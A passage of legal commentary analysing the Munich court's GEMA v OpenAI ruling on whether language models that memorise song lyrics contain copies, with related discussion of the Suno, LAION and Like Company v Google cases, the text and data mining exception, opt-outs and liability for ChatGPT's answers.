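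The parties argued about American law for acts in the United States. Suno relied on fair use, citing two 2025 decisions, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which American judges had accepted the defence for training on books. GEMA replied that Suno's generator produces copies that compete with the originals in the same market. The court necessarily rejected the fair use defence when it granted the prohibition. This part of the ruling has no direct bearing on OpenAI's appeal, because GEMA did not challenge any training in the United States in the OpenAI case.

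On outputs, the court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the altered versions of the songs and communicating them to the public. It rejected GEMA's narrower claim under the right of making available. GEMA can enforce the main prohibitions provisionally if it provides security of €150,000 for each. The judgment was not final when issued, and an appeal by Suno would go to the Higher Regional Court, which already has OpenAI's case.

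### Whether a copy needs a record of its own

Suno has made the fullest argument so far that a copy must be a definable record. Its legal expert argued that a reproduction must be a finished, independent object of expression that people can identify precisely in any context. Suno added that a copy requires a stable memory state with an address, from which the work can be played back any number of times. It also said that nobody has built a "parameter player" that reads songs out of a model's weights.

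The argument has practical appeal because if courts could identify the record, they could also establish when a company made the copy, how much of the work the copy contains and whether the company has deleted it. All of this is uncertain with model weights.

But the legal basis is weak. Suno took the requirement of precise identification from the cheese-spread judgment, which LG München I again dismissed as irrelevant to what counts as a copy. Suno also relied on the EU court's decision about football broadcasts, arguing that it forbids inferring anything about an earlier stage of the system from a later display. The Munich judges read that decision as settling only when to assess fragments that a decoder keeps overwriting. That question does not arise for a model, because its parameters remain in place.

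The court overstated its case when it claimed that under Suno's reading even a JPEG would not be a copy. A JPEG is a separate file with an address and a standard reader, so it would easily pass Suno's test. A compressed archive of many songs is a better counterexample. Some archive formats compress all the files as one block, so the data for one song depend on the data for others. Nobody would doubt that such an archive contains copies, though unlike a model, it has an index and a fixed procedure for unpacking.

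The legal writers cited in the judgment mostly support the court's position on scattered data. The court cites Pesch and Böhme and Sesing-Wagenpfeil, on whom it had already relied against OpenAI, and von Welser, who sees no obstacle in the weights holding only probability values.

They disagree more about whether a copy can exist if only someone with full access to the parameters can make the work perceptible. Pesch and Böhme think it can, but Raue, in a leading commentary, rejects this. The court again sides with Pesch and Böhme and adds, citing Sesing-Wagenpfeil, that difficulty of access may keep a work out of the public's reach but does not rule out a copy.

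The court also stated that anyone with full access to the parameters could reach the stored work repeatedly and independently of context. That goes beyond the research evidence. According to Lemley and Cooper, all known extraction methods ultimately involve some form of prompting, even when researchers have the parameters. Full access lets an engineer calculate how probable a known lyric is, which is different from reading an unknown lyric out of the parameters. The ruling does not depend on the court's statement, because GEMA had obtained the music through Suno's ordinary website.

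### How easily the work must come back

LG München I briefly rejected the idea that whether a model is a legal copy depends on how easily text can be recovered from it. The judges said that how probable and repeatable an output is may help to establish that a model has memorised a work, but is not part of the legal definition of a copy.

Lemley and Cooper reach a different view under American law, where a copy is a material object in which a work is fixed in a sufficiently permanent or stable form. They compare models with older software. Microsoft Word contains every character needed for *Harry Potter*, but nobody would say it contains the novel, because a user would have to type in the whole book. The game *No Man's Sky* generates a planet, partly at random, when the player arrives. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably not regard planets it hasn't yet generated as already present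 in the game.

The example of Word suggests a way of comparing these cases: how much information must a user still supply to obtain a given passage? Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a passage with probability *P*:

bits needed = −log₂ *P*

For a passage of 50 tokens, the results are:

| Source of the passage | Probability | Bits needed |
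|---|---|---|
| Model returns it every second time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model returns it once in 1,000 attempts | 10⁻³ | about 10 |
| Memorised, but out of practical reach | 10⁻²¹ | about 70 |
| Not memorised, each token with a probability of 10% | 10⁻⁵⁰ | about 166 |
| Free choice among 100,000 tokens each time, as with typing | 10⁻²⁵⁰ | about 830 |

A prompt also supplies information, but a song title identifies a text without containing it, much as a file name does. The table shows why Microsoft Word does not contain every text that its users could write with it. It also shows that a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts is much closer to a stored text than to one a user composes.

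Lemley and Cooper nevertheless think that such a passage is probably not a copy. They picture the model as a decision tree with a branch for every possible text. If it took 1,000 attempts to obtain a passage, it seems inconsistent to say that the model contained the one infringing answer but not the other 999. In their view, the model holds ingredients, and the text exists only once the software combines them.

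The best reply to their argument is in their own discussion. The passage from the book had a probability of one in 1,000, while the 999 other answers may each have had a probability of one in 100 million. The passage was so much more likely because the model was trained on the book. They concede that this difference is meaningful and call their conclusion tentative. It is a prediction of what American courts will do, and they find the result unsatisfying as policy.

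The result of a test based on how easily text can be extracted also depends on the method used. The same weights can return a passage once in 1,000 attempts under random sampling and every time under greedy decoding. If courts judged ease by the company's product, the company could change the legal status of its weights by changing a setting. If they judged it by the best available method, that status would change whenever researchers improved their tools, as Lemley and Cooper accept. Whether text can be recovered also depends on the method, though to a lesser degree.

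A test based on recoverability needs a lower limit, and the ease of recovering the text at least provides one. A model gives some probability to almost any text, including songs nobody has written yet, so the mere possibility of producing a text cannot make the model a copy. The Munich court deals with this by requiring simple prompts and ruling out coincidence. In effect, its finding of fact takes some account of ease, even though its legal definition excludes it.

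Lemley and Cooper also point out that if a model is a copy, each duplicate of its weights would be another copy of every work it contains, whether or not anyone retrieves those works. A developer that lets the public download its weights would therefore face greater legal exposure than one that keeps them on its own servers, although its model may be no more harmful. This is a reason for legislators to consider special rules, but it doesn't show that the weights contain no copies.

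### Memorisation and copying in the scholarly debate

The Munich court cited Cooper and Grimmelmann for its finding that models memorise. In the version of their definition that Haviv and colleagues quote, a model has memorised a specific piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that a model that has memorised data is legally a copy of that data.

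The court's own standard is looser, requiring only that the original remain recognisable. Judges usually apply this test when they compare a song with an alleged imitation. The 15 words of "Männer" are hardly a substantial portion of the song, and Suno's recordings were adaptations. A recognisable fragment can infringe copyright, but it is weaker evidence of what a model retains than the near-exact text described in the definition.

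Cooper co-wrote both this article and the later one with Lemley, but the two articles differ on the law. The later article still treats a one-in-1,000 chance of extracting a text as showing that the model has memorised it, but no longer concludes that the model therefore contains a copy. OpenAI could argue that one of the court's own authorities now separates memorisation from copying, though this would help it only with works that are hard to extract.

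Haviv and colleagues accept that a model encodes information about its training data, but deny that recovering a text proves the model contains a copy. Their best example is an encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to. It holds the same information as the readable file, but arguably isn't a copy, because earlier cases on digital technology looked at whether people could retrieve the work. They draw a similar distinction between a hard drive with a file on it and one from which an investigator can reconstruct a deleted file using special techniques and prior knowledge.

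These examples fit text that a model has memorised but never returns. A user who would need another 70 bits of information to find a passage is in much the same position as someone without the key. The examples do not fit the nine lyrics well. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to use a neutral reader, comparable to PDF software, and GEMA came close to that by putting ordinary questions to OpenAI's own product. Haviv and colleagues also acknowledge that some models plainly contain copies, such as a simple type whose parameters are the training data.

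Their comparison with brain scans is less persuasive, because a language model produces the text directly. Researchers can reconstruct a picture a person is looking at from their brain activity, and nobody would say the brain contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper point out, however, that the scanner delivers only an indirect trace, which a separate system trained on images turns into a picture.

Haviv and colleagues, whose analysis is mainly confined to American law, also rely on the principle that a person must do something deliberate to be directly liable for a copy. In a case about remote video recorders, a court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. This may matter for a chatbot's answers, but users do not create the weights. A company trains the model and installs it on servers before anyone enters a prompt.

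Some scholars argue that internal copies should be excluded altogether, because copyright protects works as communication and a machine's internal processing communicates nothing. EU law leaves little room for this view, because its exceptions for temporary technical copies and data mining would be largely unnecessary if copies that nobody reads did not count as copies.

### American rulings on weights

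American courts have not decided whether memorised text makes a model a copy, but they have rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. Lemley and Cooper cite such decisions in cases against Stability AI and Meta. The judge in the Meta case called the theory "nonsensical". An adaptation, which American law calls a derivative work, must be substantially similar to the original, and a model's weights do not resemble the works in its training data.

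The US Copyright Office takes a view closer to the Munich court's. It stated in 2025 that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so any works they contain are fixed copies too. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case in support. The statement also doesn't settle when weights "contain" a work, which is the question on which the tests differ.

### The nine lyrics under each test

OpenAI would win the part of the appeal about its models if the Higher Regional Court required a definable record, because nobody can identify one for any of the nine songs. A test of how easily the lyrics can be recovered would help OpenAI much less on the present evidence, because simple questions brought back most of the text of five lyrics. OpenAI might remove "Männer" and perhaps "36 Grad" from the case if it showed that the passages from those songs rarely appear.

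A test based on how easily text can be recovered would matter more for works outside the case. Famous songs would usually meet that test, but most books, articles and little-known songs would not. Rightsholders would have to prove that the text is easy to recover for each work and each model, and a company could defend itself with measurements from its own weights. Under the Regional Court's test, such measurements help the company only if they show that the model did not retain the work at all.

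## Whether the text and data mining exception covers the copies

Even if GPT-4 and GPT-4o contain copies of the nine lyrics in the legal sense, the text and data mining exception may still permit them. This is OpenAI's main defence, but the Regional Court held that the exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model.

Developers that train models on European texts without licences generally rely on the same exception, so this part of the appeal could affect far more works than the nine songs in the case.

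### What the exception permits

The 2019 directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. A drug company does this when its software searches thousands of medical articles for side effects that often occur together. The analysis itself does not infringe copyright, because copyright does not protect facts and statistics. But the software usually has to copy the articles first, and without an exception the company would need permission for those copies.

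Section 44b of the German Copyright Act gives that permission to anyone, including commercial companies, and requires no payment. It sets four conditions:

- The company has lawful access to the work.
- It copies the work for text and data mining.
- It deletes the copy once it no longer needs it for that purpose.
- The rightsholder has not opted out. For works available online, an opt-out counts only if it is in machine-readable form.

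Section 60d is more generous, but fewer people can use it:

| | Section 44b | Section 60d |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rely on it | Anyone | Research organisations and a few others, such as libraries and archives |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | Yes | No |
| How long the user may keep copies | As long as the mining requires them | As long as research or the checking of results requires them, with security measures |

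Neither section allows a company to offer the works to the general public.

### Why the court excluded memorised lyrics

Software can learn a lot from a text without keeping it. According to LG München I, it can extract rules of syntax, common terms and links between meanings, as well as information about an author's choice of words and use of repetition. The court accepted that a developer may put all of this into a model's parameters. In its view, the exception covers copies made to prepare for this analysis, such as a web page converted to another file format or loaded into a computer's working memory.

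The court treated a memorised lyric differently because the model retains the work itself as well as information about it. Article 4 of the directive covers copies "for the purposes of text and data mining", and a lyric in the parameters serves no further analysis. OpenAI had weakened its position by saying that its models are not designed to reproduce training data. The court concluded that, on this account, the copies were unintended, so OpenAI could not have made them for text and data mining. It added that deliberate copies would not serve that purpose either.

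The court also refused to apply the exception by analogy. Judges can extend a rule to a situation that legislators overlooked if the interests at stake are comparable. The court was willing to assume that legislators had overlooked memorisation, but it found the interests too different. Copies made only for analysis do not affect the author's commercial interest in the work, so legislators could allow them without payment. The court said that copies in a model do lasting damage to that interest. Extending the exception to them would leave authors unpaid and make them bear a risk that comes entirely from the developer.

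The court inferred this damage from the copying itself and did not examine whether the songwriters had lost income. This is a normal way to reason about an exclusive right, but it is a weak answer to someone who disputes that the copying causes harm.

The court remarked that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation, a point that applies well beyond the nine songs. It noted that experts are discussing a new exception that would permit such training if authors are paid, but that this is not the law.

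### OpenAI's argument that the exception would be empty

OpenAI argues that legislators cannot have permitted AI training while prohibiting its unavoidable results. It cites the European Commission's April 2018 communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* as evidence that EU legislators knew developers were training models on huge amounts of data and introduced the exception partly for that reason. If training necessarily leaves copies of some texts in a model, OpenAI says, the exception must cover those copies too. Otherwise, the exception would not serve its purpose, stated in recital 18 of the directive, of helping people develop new applications and technologies.

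The first part of this argument is strong, and the court accepted it. The court added that the German legislature had expressly mentioned machine learning when it introduced section 44b. But Verfassungsblog (2025) described a continuing debate about whether the exception applies to generative AI at all. The European Commission agrees with OpenAI on this point. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen has insisted that AI training benefits from the exception, according to CEPA, an American think tank, while the European Parliament has been considering whether to require developers to take licences.

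The second part is harder to dismiss than the judgment suggests. It is undisputed in the case that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from generating training text. OpenAI can combine this with the court's remark to argue that the exception, which supposedly applies to AI training, would almost never protect anyone who trains a language model, because it would exclude a result they can't fully prevent.

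GEMA can fairly reply that the exception would still cover the copying needed to assemble training data, and many kinds of analysis that leave no copy behind, such as the search for side effects. It can also reply that language models do not retain most of the text they are trained on, as the experiments on books showed. A court could therefore hold that the exception covers training in general, and that a developer needs a licence only for the works its model has memorised.

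This narrower rule would support the ruling on the nine lyrics without relying on the remark about unavoidable memorisation. Developers would still be unable to know in advance exactly which works a model will memorise. But they know that famous and often repeated texts are most at risk, and they can license those or remove duplicates.

What legislators knew in 2018 helps either side less than it seems. Even if they knew about AI training, they probably had no view on whether a model may memorise song lyrics. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, two years before the GPT-2 study on which the court relied appeared.

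### The wording and the recitals

The phrase "for the purposes of text and data mining" can be read in two ways. The court reads it as covering only copies that software makes in order to analyse them. OpenAI needs it to cover any copy that arises while someone is mining text.

The rule on keeping copies supports the court. Article 4(2) of the directive allows a company to keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires them. This limit makes sense for a folder of downloaded web pages, which a developer can delete after training, but little sense for a lyric in the weights, which the analysis no longer needs once training ends. OpenAI replied that any such copies last only as long as the model is in operation, but operating a chatbot for customers is not the same as analysing the training data.

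The German duty to delete copies after training is a further problem for OpenAI. OpenAI says nobody can make a model unlearn a text, so it could not meet this duty even if section 44b initially permitted the copies. GEMA had argued that the exception cannot justify permanent copies in any case. The lower court did not rely on the duty to delete, so the Higher Regional Court could add this ground if it upholds the result.

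OpenAI also copies whatever a finished model contains when it installs the model on another server, and it does this to serve customers rather than to analyse texts. An exception for copies made during training would not obviously cover these later copies.

OpenAI's best reply is that a model may need to retain some texts to learn well. The theoretical proofs that Haviv and colleagues review partly support this. But even an unavoidable copy may not be useful for the analysis. OpenAI would have to show that keeping the exact words of a chorus helps a model to learn German, and the proofs do not establish this.

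The recitals, which explain a directive's aims, are less decisive than the articles:

| Recital | What it contains | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The law should be future-proof, but protection for authors should remain high | Both |
| 8 | Uses outside any exception require the rightsholder's permission | GEMA, though only after a court has decided how far the exception goes |
| 17 | Any harm to rightsholders should be minimal, so they receive no compensation | Mainly GEMA, with a qualification |
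| 18 | Companies use text and data mining to develop new technologies; rightsholders can license uses outside the exceptions | Both |

The court used recital 17 to reject the analogy, but the recital's sentence about minimal harm refers to the separate exception for scientific research. Harm is described as minimal there because only research bodies can use that exception. The next sentence rules out compensation for text and data mining in general. OpenAI can fairly say that legislators never promised that commercial mining would do only minimal harm. This weakens one of the court's arguments, but not the argument from the wording of Article 4.

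On balance, the Regional Court's reading of the exception is the better one for memorised lyrics. Its remark that training on protected works might fall outside the exception altogether is much easier to challenge, and the Higher Regional Court could drop it without changing the outcome for GEMA.

### Research, incidental use and consent

OpenAI also invoked section 60d, under which GEMA's opt-out would not matter. It wanted the court to assess the group as a whole, including the non-profit parent, so that its subsidiaries' commercial activities would not disqualify it.

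The court accepted that a research organisation may earn money. But if it pursues commercial purposes, it must either reinvest all its profits in research or work in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. OpenAI had not claimed to meet either condition. It could try to do so on appeal, but it would struggle to present a subscription chatbot as part of an organisation whose main aim is research.

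OpenAI's second defence was section 57, which permits copying a work that is merely incidental to the main subject, such as a poster in the background of a film scene. OpenAI argued that nine lyrics are trivial and dispensable beside the whole training set. It added that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages and an important source of its data, aims to collect as much of the web as possible, not protected works in particular.

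The court replied that an incidental work requires a main work, and that OpenAI had not explained why a training set should count as one. This reasoning is open to some criticism, because section 57 refers to the main subject of the copying, which need not be a protected work. OpenAI would probably lose anyway. Every text in a very large collection is trivial compared with the rest, so OpenAI's argument would allow someone to copy an entire library by treating each book as incidental.

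OpenAI's third defence was that the rightsholders had consented. German law recognises a simple form of consent that does not amount to a licence. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that an artist who puts pictures online without blocking search engines has to expect them to show small preview images. OpenAI argued that the rightsholders had likewise put the lyrics online, or let others do so, without technical protection. It said that training language models has been one of the usual uses of freely accessible text since 2018.

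GEMA denied that the rightsholders had agreed to free access and said that neither they nor the public knew about such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The court did not decide whether the lyrics had been freely accessible with consent, which OpenAI would have had to prove. It held that rightsholders did not have to expect AI training, let alone copies inside a model, which even the developer regards as a "rare bug".

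The court's best argument on consent is that OpenAI's theory would make section 44b largely pointless. Legislators attached conditions to the exception, including an opt-out and a duty to delete. If putting a text online meant consenting to AI training, developers could ignore those conditions. An appeal court may find the 2018 date debatable, but this objection would remain.

### Opting out on other people's websites

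The Regional Court did not have to decide whether GEMA had validly opted out, because it held that the exception did not cover the copies. If the Higher Regional Court disagrees, the outcome on the models could depend on whether the opt-out was valid.

The parties disagree about what an opt-out has to look like. OpenAI relies on robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages they may collect. It said it had respected these files when compiling its training data. According to OpenAI, each of the nine lyrics came from a website that had no such file or whose file did not exclude CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. OpenAI called robots.txt the market standard and said nobody could reasonably expect it to name all its sources.

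GEMA relies on a notice on its website covering all the works it represents. OpenAI objected that the notice had appeared in the site's legal information only in 2024, that GEMA had no authority to declare it and that software could not read it. GEMA had already referred to a notice on the site in a letter of December 2023, but the letter itself was not machine-readable.

GEMA argued that robots.txt protects songs poorly because it can block a folder or a pattern of web addresses but cannot identify a particular work or specify which uses the rightsholder allows. GEMA also argued that OpenAI must prove there was no opt-out for every source from which it took a lyric, since each use of a source involves a separate copy. It submitted screenshots showing opt-outs on most of the websites OpenAI had named.

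"Most" may not be enough for GEMA if a single unrestricted source suffices, as OpenAI's argument implies. But that argument has a serious weakness. Section 44b leaves the opt-out to the rightsholder, and a songwriter cannot edit the robots.txt files of the many websites where other people post famous lyrics. A fan site's operator owns no rights in "Bochum", so the operator's failure to opt out cannot be treated as the songwriter's decision.

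GEMA's solution, a notice on its own website, does not reach a crawler that finds "Bochum" on a fan site. Even if it did, the crawler would need a way to match the text to GEMA's repertoire. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that opt-outs work only if they are standardised and machine-readable. A standard would reduce uncertainty for developers, but it would not help songwriters much if it worked only on a rightsholder's own pages.

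The dates are also a problem for GEMA. It obtained its members' authority to opt out in May 2022, but most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, according to OpenAI's technical report on the model. A notice by GEMA could hardly have stopped OpenAI from collecting those texts, although a songwriter or publisher might have opted out earlier. GEMA's notice could matter more for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

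Lawful access may be a simpler argument for GEMA, which told the court that it had granted no licences for online use of the nine lyrics. If OpenAI took a lyric from a site that had no right to publish it, the company may not have had lawful access, even if the site had no robots.txt file. The court did not examine lawful access in the OpenAI case. In the later case against Suno, it found that Suno lacked lawful access, The Freelance reports.

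### The Hamburg rulings on LAION

German courts had already considered the exception in a case about a photograph. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that published a dataset of nearly six billion links to images, each with a description. In 2021 LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website to check with software whether the image matched its description. The site's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

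The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024. It held that section 60d covered the download because LAION was doing non-commercial research, which included compiling a dataset for later research. The court did not have to decide whether the agency's terms were a valid opt-out under section 44b, but it was inclined to think they were, because modern AI software can interpret ordinary language.

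The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, a month after the Munich ruling. It held that both section 44b and section 60d permitted the download. It found that the terms of use were not an effective opt-out because Kneschke had not shown that the technology available in 2021 could read and act on them. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

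Both rulings concern a copy that LAION made to assemble a dataset, which did not itself contain the photographs. They are therefore consistent with the Munich court's view that the exception covers such copies, and they do not address works that remain in a model.

The Hamburg appeal ruling helps OpenAI on the opt-out. If the state of technology at the time of copying is decisive, an ordinary notice on GEMA's website would probably not count as an opt-out for the data behind GPT-4. The ruling does not bind the Higher Regional Court in Munich, which has the same rank. A decision by the Federal Court of Justice would carry much more weight.

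### Like Company v Google at the EU Court of Justice

The Regional Court decided not to ask the EU Court of Justice about the exception, but a Hungarian court had already done so. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. The company's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when a user asked Gemini for a summary, the answer included details that were not in the article, such as the dimensions of a pool.

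The Hungarian court referred four questions to Luxembourg. Two of them are about training:

- Is using press articles to train a language model a reproduction of them?
- If so, does the text and data mining exception permit it?

The other two questions are whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce articles or make them available to the public. The case reached the EU Court in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller, reports that the Grand Chamber, which usually hears the most important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026.

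Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* calls the question about the exception "the billion-euro question", but finds its connection to the facts of this case "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, an association of legal scholars, saw a risk in using this case to make general law and urged the Court to be cautious (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*).

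Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Munich court had cited an earlier opinion of his to support its broad definition of reproduction. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to declare both questions about training inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Like Company was also relying on a press publishers' right that covers only online uses, which do not include training.

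In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) gives his view that the text and data mining exception, as a rule, permits developers to use protected works for training. He also concludes that training involves acts of reproduction. Bonadio (2026), however, argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article funded by Google, that training encodes statistical patterns without fixing protected expression. Bonadio adds that even if training does involve reproduction, the exception would cover temporary copies made in the process, but a memorised lyric remains in the model for as long as the model exists.

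OpenAI can use Szpunar's opinion against the Munich court's broadest remark, that the exception fails whenever developers cannot completely prevent memorisation. That would be an odd result if the exception permits training as a rule. Szpunar also considered the general EU requirement that an exception must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm rightsholders, and found that it did not call for a narrower reading. The opinion helps OpenAI less on the nine lyrics, because the Munich court also accepts that the exception applies to training, and a general rule about training could still allow a different result where a model retains a work. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

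His comments on opt-outs give both sides some support. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that he regards robots.txt as a suitable way to opt out, but that terms of use may also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. He would not allow developers to collect texts from obviously illegal sources, which could include unlicensed lyrics sites. He also rejected, according to Rijo, Google's argument that publishers implicitly license freely accessible articles for use in a chatbot's answers. That argument concerned live retrieval, not training, but its rejection makes OpenAI's similar defence look weaker.

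By early December 2026 the Court does not appear to have given judgment, and KIberblick reported in November that no date had been set. The opinion binds nobody. The judgment will bind the Hungarian court and, according to the Court's press release, other national courts dealing with a similar problem. How much it restricts the Higher Regional Court in Munich depends on which questions the judges answer:

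| Possible ruling on training | Effect on the Munich appeal |
|---|---|
| The questions are inadmissible, as Szpunar proposes | No binding answer on the exception; his reasoning can persuade but not bind |
| The exception covers training in general | Binding, but the Regional Court already accepts this; memorised works may remain an open question |
| The exception also covers works that remain in a model | OpenAI wins the argument about the exception's scope, and the opt-out and the other conditions become decisive |
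| The exception does not cover the training of generative AI | OpenAI loses its main defence, whether or not a model has memorised the work |

The answers on chatbot outputs would bind the Munich court only where they interpret the general rights of reproduction and making available, which both songwriters and publishers have. The special right of press publishers does not apply to song lyrics. Gemini also fetched articles from the web while answering, whereas ChatGPT produced the nine lyrics without searching online.

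## Who is responsible for lyrics in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI could win every argument about its models on appeal and still lose over ChatGPT's answers, because the Regional Court issued separate prohibitions for copies in the models and for the answers. The one on answers forbids both OpenAI companies to copy the nine lyrics or make them available to the public through a chatbot, in full, in part or in altered form. A judge can check the basis for it just by comparing ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics.

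The two parts are still connected, because the court mentioned memorisation repeatedly when it explained why OpenAI is responsible for the answers. It used the word both for a fact, that the models retained the lyrics, and for its legal consequence, that the models contain copies. An appeal court could accept the fact and reject the consequence. The steps in LG München I's reasoning would then fare as follows:

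| Step | Role of memorisation | If the models contain no legal copy |
|---|---|---|
| The answers were not independent creations | One reason, besides the training and the simple prompts | Stands on the other reasons |
| The answers contain protected parts of the lyrics | None | Unaffected |
| Devices and servers hold copies of the answers | None | Unaffected |
| OpenAI, not the user, made those copies | One of several reasons | Probably stands |
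| OpenAI made the lyrics available to the public | Users can call up lyrics the models have memorised | Open to attack, although the court said this right requires no fixed copy |

GEMA would be worse off if the Higher Regional Court also rejected the finding that the lyrics came from OpenAI's models, because the lower court held OpenAI responsible largely for that reason. But the appeal judges would then need another explanation of where the lyrics came from.

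### Short passages and invented verses

Under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, exploiting an altered version of a work requires the author's consent unless the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the original. The court looked for original elements of each lyric that a reader could still recognise in the answer. It cited a 2025 opinion in a furniture case, in which Advocate General Szpunar gave more weight to the details that make a work personal than to the overall impression. If ChatGPT adds an invented verse below a genuine chorus, the overall impression changes, but the chorus remains recognisable.

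GEMA had also argued that the rule could never cover a machine's text, because only a human creation can keep a sufficient distance. The court did not need this argument, because it found all nine answers too close to the originals.

OpenAI's better objection is about length. Copyright protects a passage only if the passage itself reflects its author's free and creative choices. There is no minimum number of words. In a 2009 case about a Danish press-cuttings service, the EU Court of Justice accepted that an 11-word extract may be enough.

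The 25-word refrain of "36 Grad" has four lines of eight to ten syllables in rhyming couplets. The court noted that one phrase is both a command and a wish, and that another reverses a common saying. It added that the song presents heat as part of a happy, exceptional state rather than a burden. The case for copyright protection is good, since another songwriter describing a hot summer would be very unlikely to write the same rhymes and twist.

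It is less clear that the 15 words from "Männer" are original enough for copyright. They form four short parallel statements that begin with the same word. The court found them original because of their rhythm, their plain, almost poster-like language and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. It added that the text presents a modern and ambivalent image of men. This last reason is weak, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, and any songwriter may present men in this way. Without it, the argument for originality rests on the arrangement of four very simple sentences, which another court could reasonably find too slight.

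### Copies on the device and in the chat history

A user's phone or computer has to hold an answer in its working memory to display it. OpenAI also saves registered users' answers in their chat history, on cloud servers it provides. The court treated both copies as reproductions, and neither depends on what the model contains.

The copy in the chat history is the stronger basis for GEMA's claim. It is kept on OpenAI's servers and users can reopen it, while the copy in working memory exists only briefly and on the user's device. EU law exempts some transient copies, but the court did not discuss that exemption for the answers, and its summary of OpenAI's defences does not mention it. Even if the exemption covered the copy in working memory, it would hardly cover a conversation that the user can reopen months later.

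### Making the lyrics available to the public

The right of making available covers offering a work, so a website that posts a lyric without permission infringes it even if nobody visits the page. The court applied the same principle to ChatGPT. Anyone with an internet connection could ask for the lyrics, and limited use did not require registration. The fact that each answer goes to one person does not help OpenAI, because the court also counted people who have access one after another.

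EU law also requires a new technical means or a "new public", meaning people the rightsholder did not have in mind when permitting the original publication. OpenAI said the lyrics were already on the internet with the rightsholders' consent. The court replied that posting a work on a second website without consent reaches a new public even if the first posting was lawful, and that this must apply even more strongly to an AI model.

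OpenAI objected that it does not keep lyrics ready for anyone to retrieve, and that an answer may differ from whatever the model does contain. The court answered that making a work available is a use in intangible form and requires no fixed copy. It also considered differences in the wording irrelevant, because the possibility of retrieval is enough.

This is probably the weakest step in the ruling's reasoning on ChatGPT's answers. On a website, the text exists before the visitor arrives. If an appeal court decided that a model contains no lyrics, it would have to explain what ChatGPT offers the public before anyone asks a question. At this point in its ruling, the Regional Court itself described the lyrics as memorised in the models. In its later ruling against Suno, the court rejected GEMA's claim under this right and relied on the general right of communication to the public.

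In case its claim under the narrower right of making available failed, GEMA also asked the court to prohibit OpenAI from communicating the lyrics to the public in any other way. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an article about Like Company's case against Google, supports this alternative claim. It argues that AI answers may fall under the general right of communication to the public, especially when a company offers them through a public interface. OpenAI might therefore gain little from winning on making available.

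OpenAI also gives users a public link to each chat, and search engines can index these links. Lyrics in a linked chat are much like text on any other web page. But a user who shares the link has done more than ask a question, which would help OpenAI argue that the user is responsible.

### What the prompt contributes

According to OpenAI, the user makes the copy, because the prompt starts an automatic process and largely determines the answer. The company said that an operator does not know in advance what its model will generate. It also argued that, because it offers a general-purpose technology, the court should limit its liability as courts have for search engines and platforms.

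The court had to apply separate tests to copying and to communication to the public. For copying, German courts ask who carries out the technical act of copying, and they apply criminal law's rules on perpetrators and accomplices, under which control over the act is decisive. For communication to the public, EU law distinguishes a company that itself gives people access to a work from an intermediary that only provides the infrastructure. An intermediary is liable only in certain circumstances, and courts look mainly at whether it plays a central role and acts deliberately.

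The court reached the same result under both tests. OpenAI operates the models, chose the training data, ran the training and designed the architecture, while GEMA's simple questions specified no content. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* summarises the point that the architecture and the training are solely in the provider's sphere.

OpenAI compared its service with two kinds of service that courts had treated more leniently. The first was an online radio recorder, which automatically records the programmes a customer chooses, so the Federal Court of Justice treats the customer as the maker of the copy. The second was a sales platform, where the sellers write the offers. The Regional Court rejected both comparisons because OpenAI determines what its models contain. GEMA argued that a chatbot also differs from a search engine because it replaces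 the source instead of leading users to it.

These distinctions are convincing. A recorder or a platform handles content that somebody else supplies during use, but ChatGPT's users received words that OpenAI had put into its training data beforehand. The court does overstate OpenAI's role when it says the lyrics were "selected" for training. OpenAI collected web pages in bulk, and probably nobody there picked out "Bochum", but a company can control a process without reading everything that goes into it.

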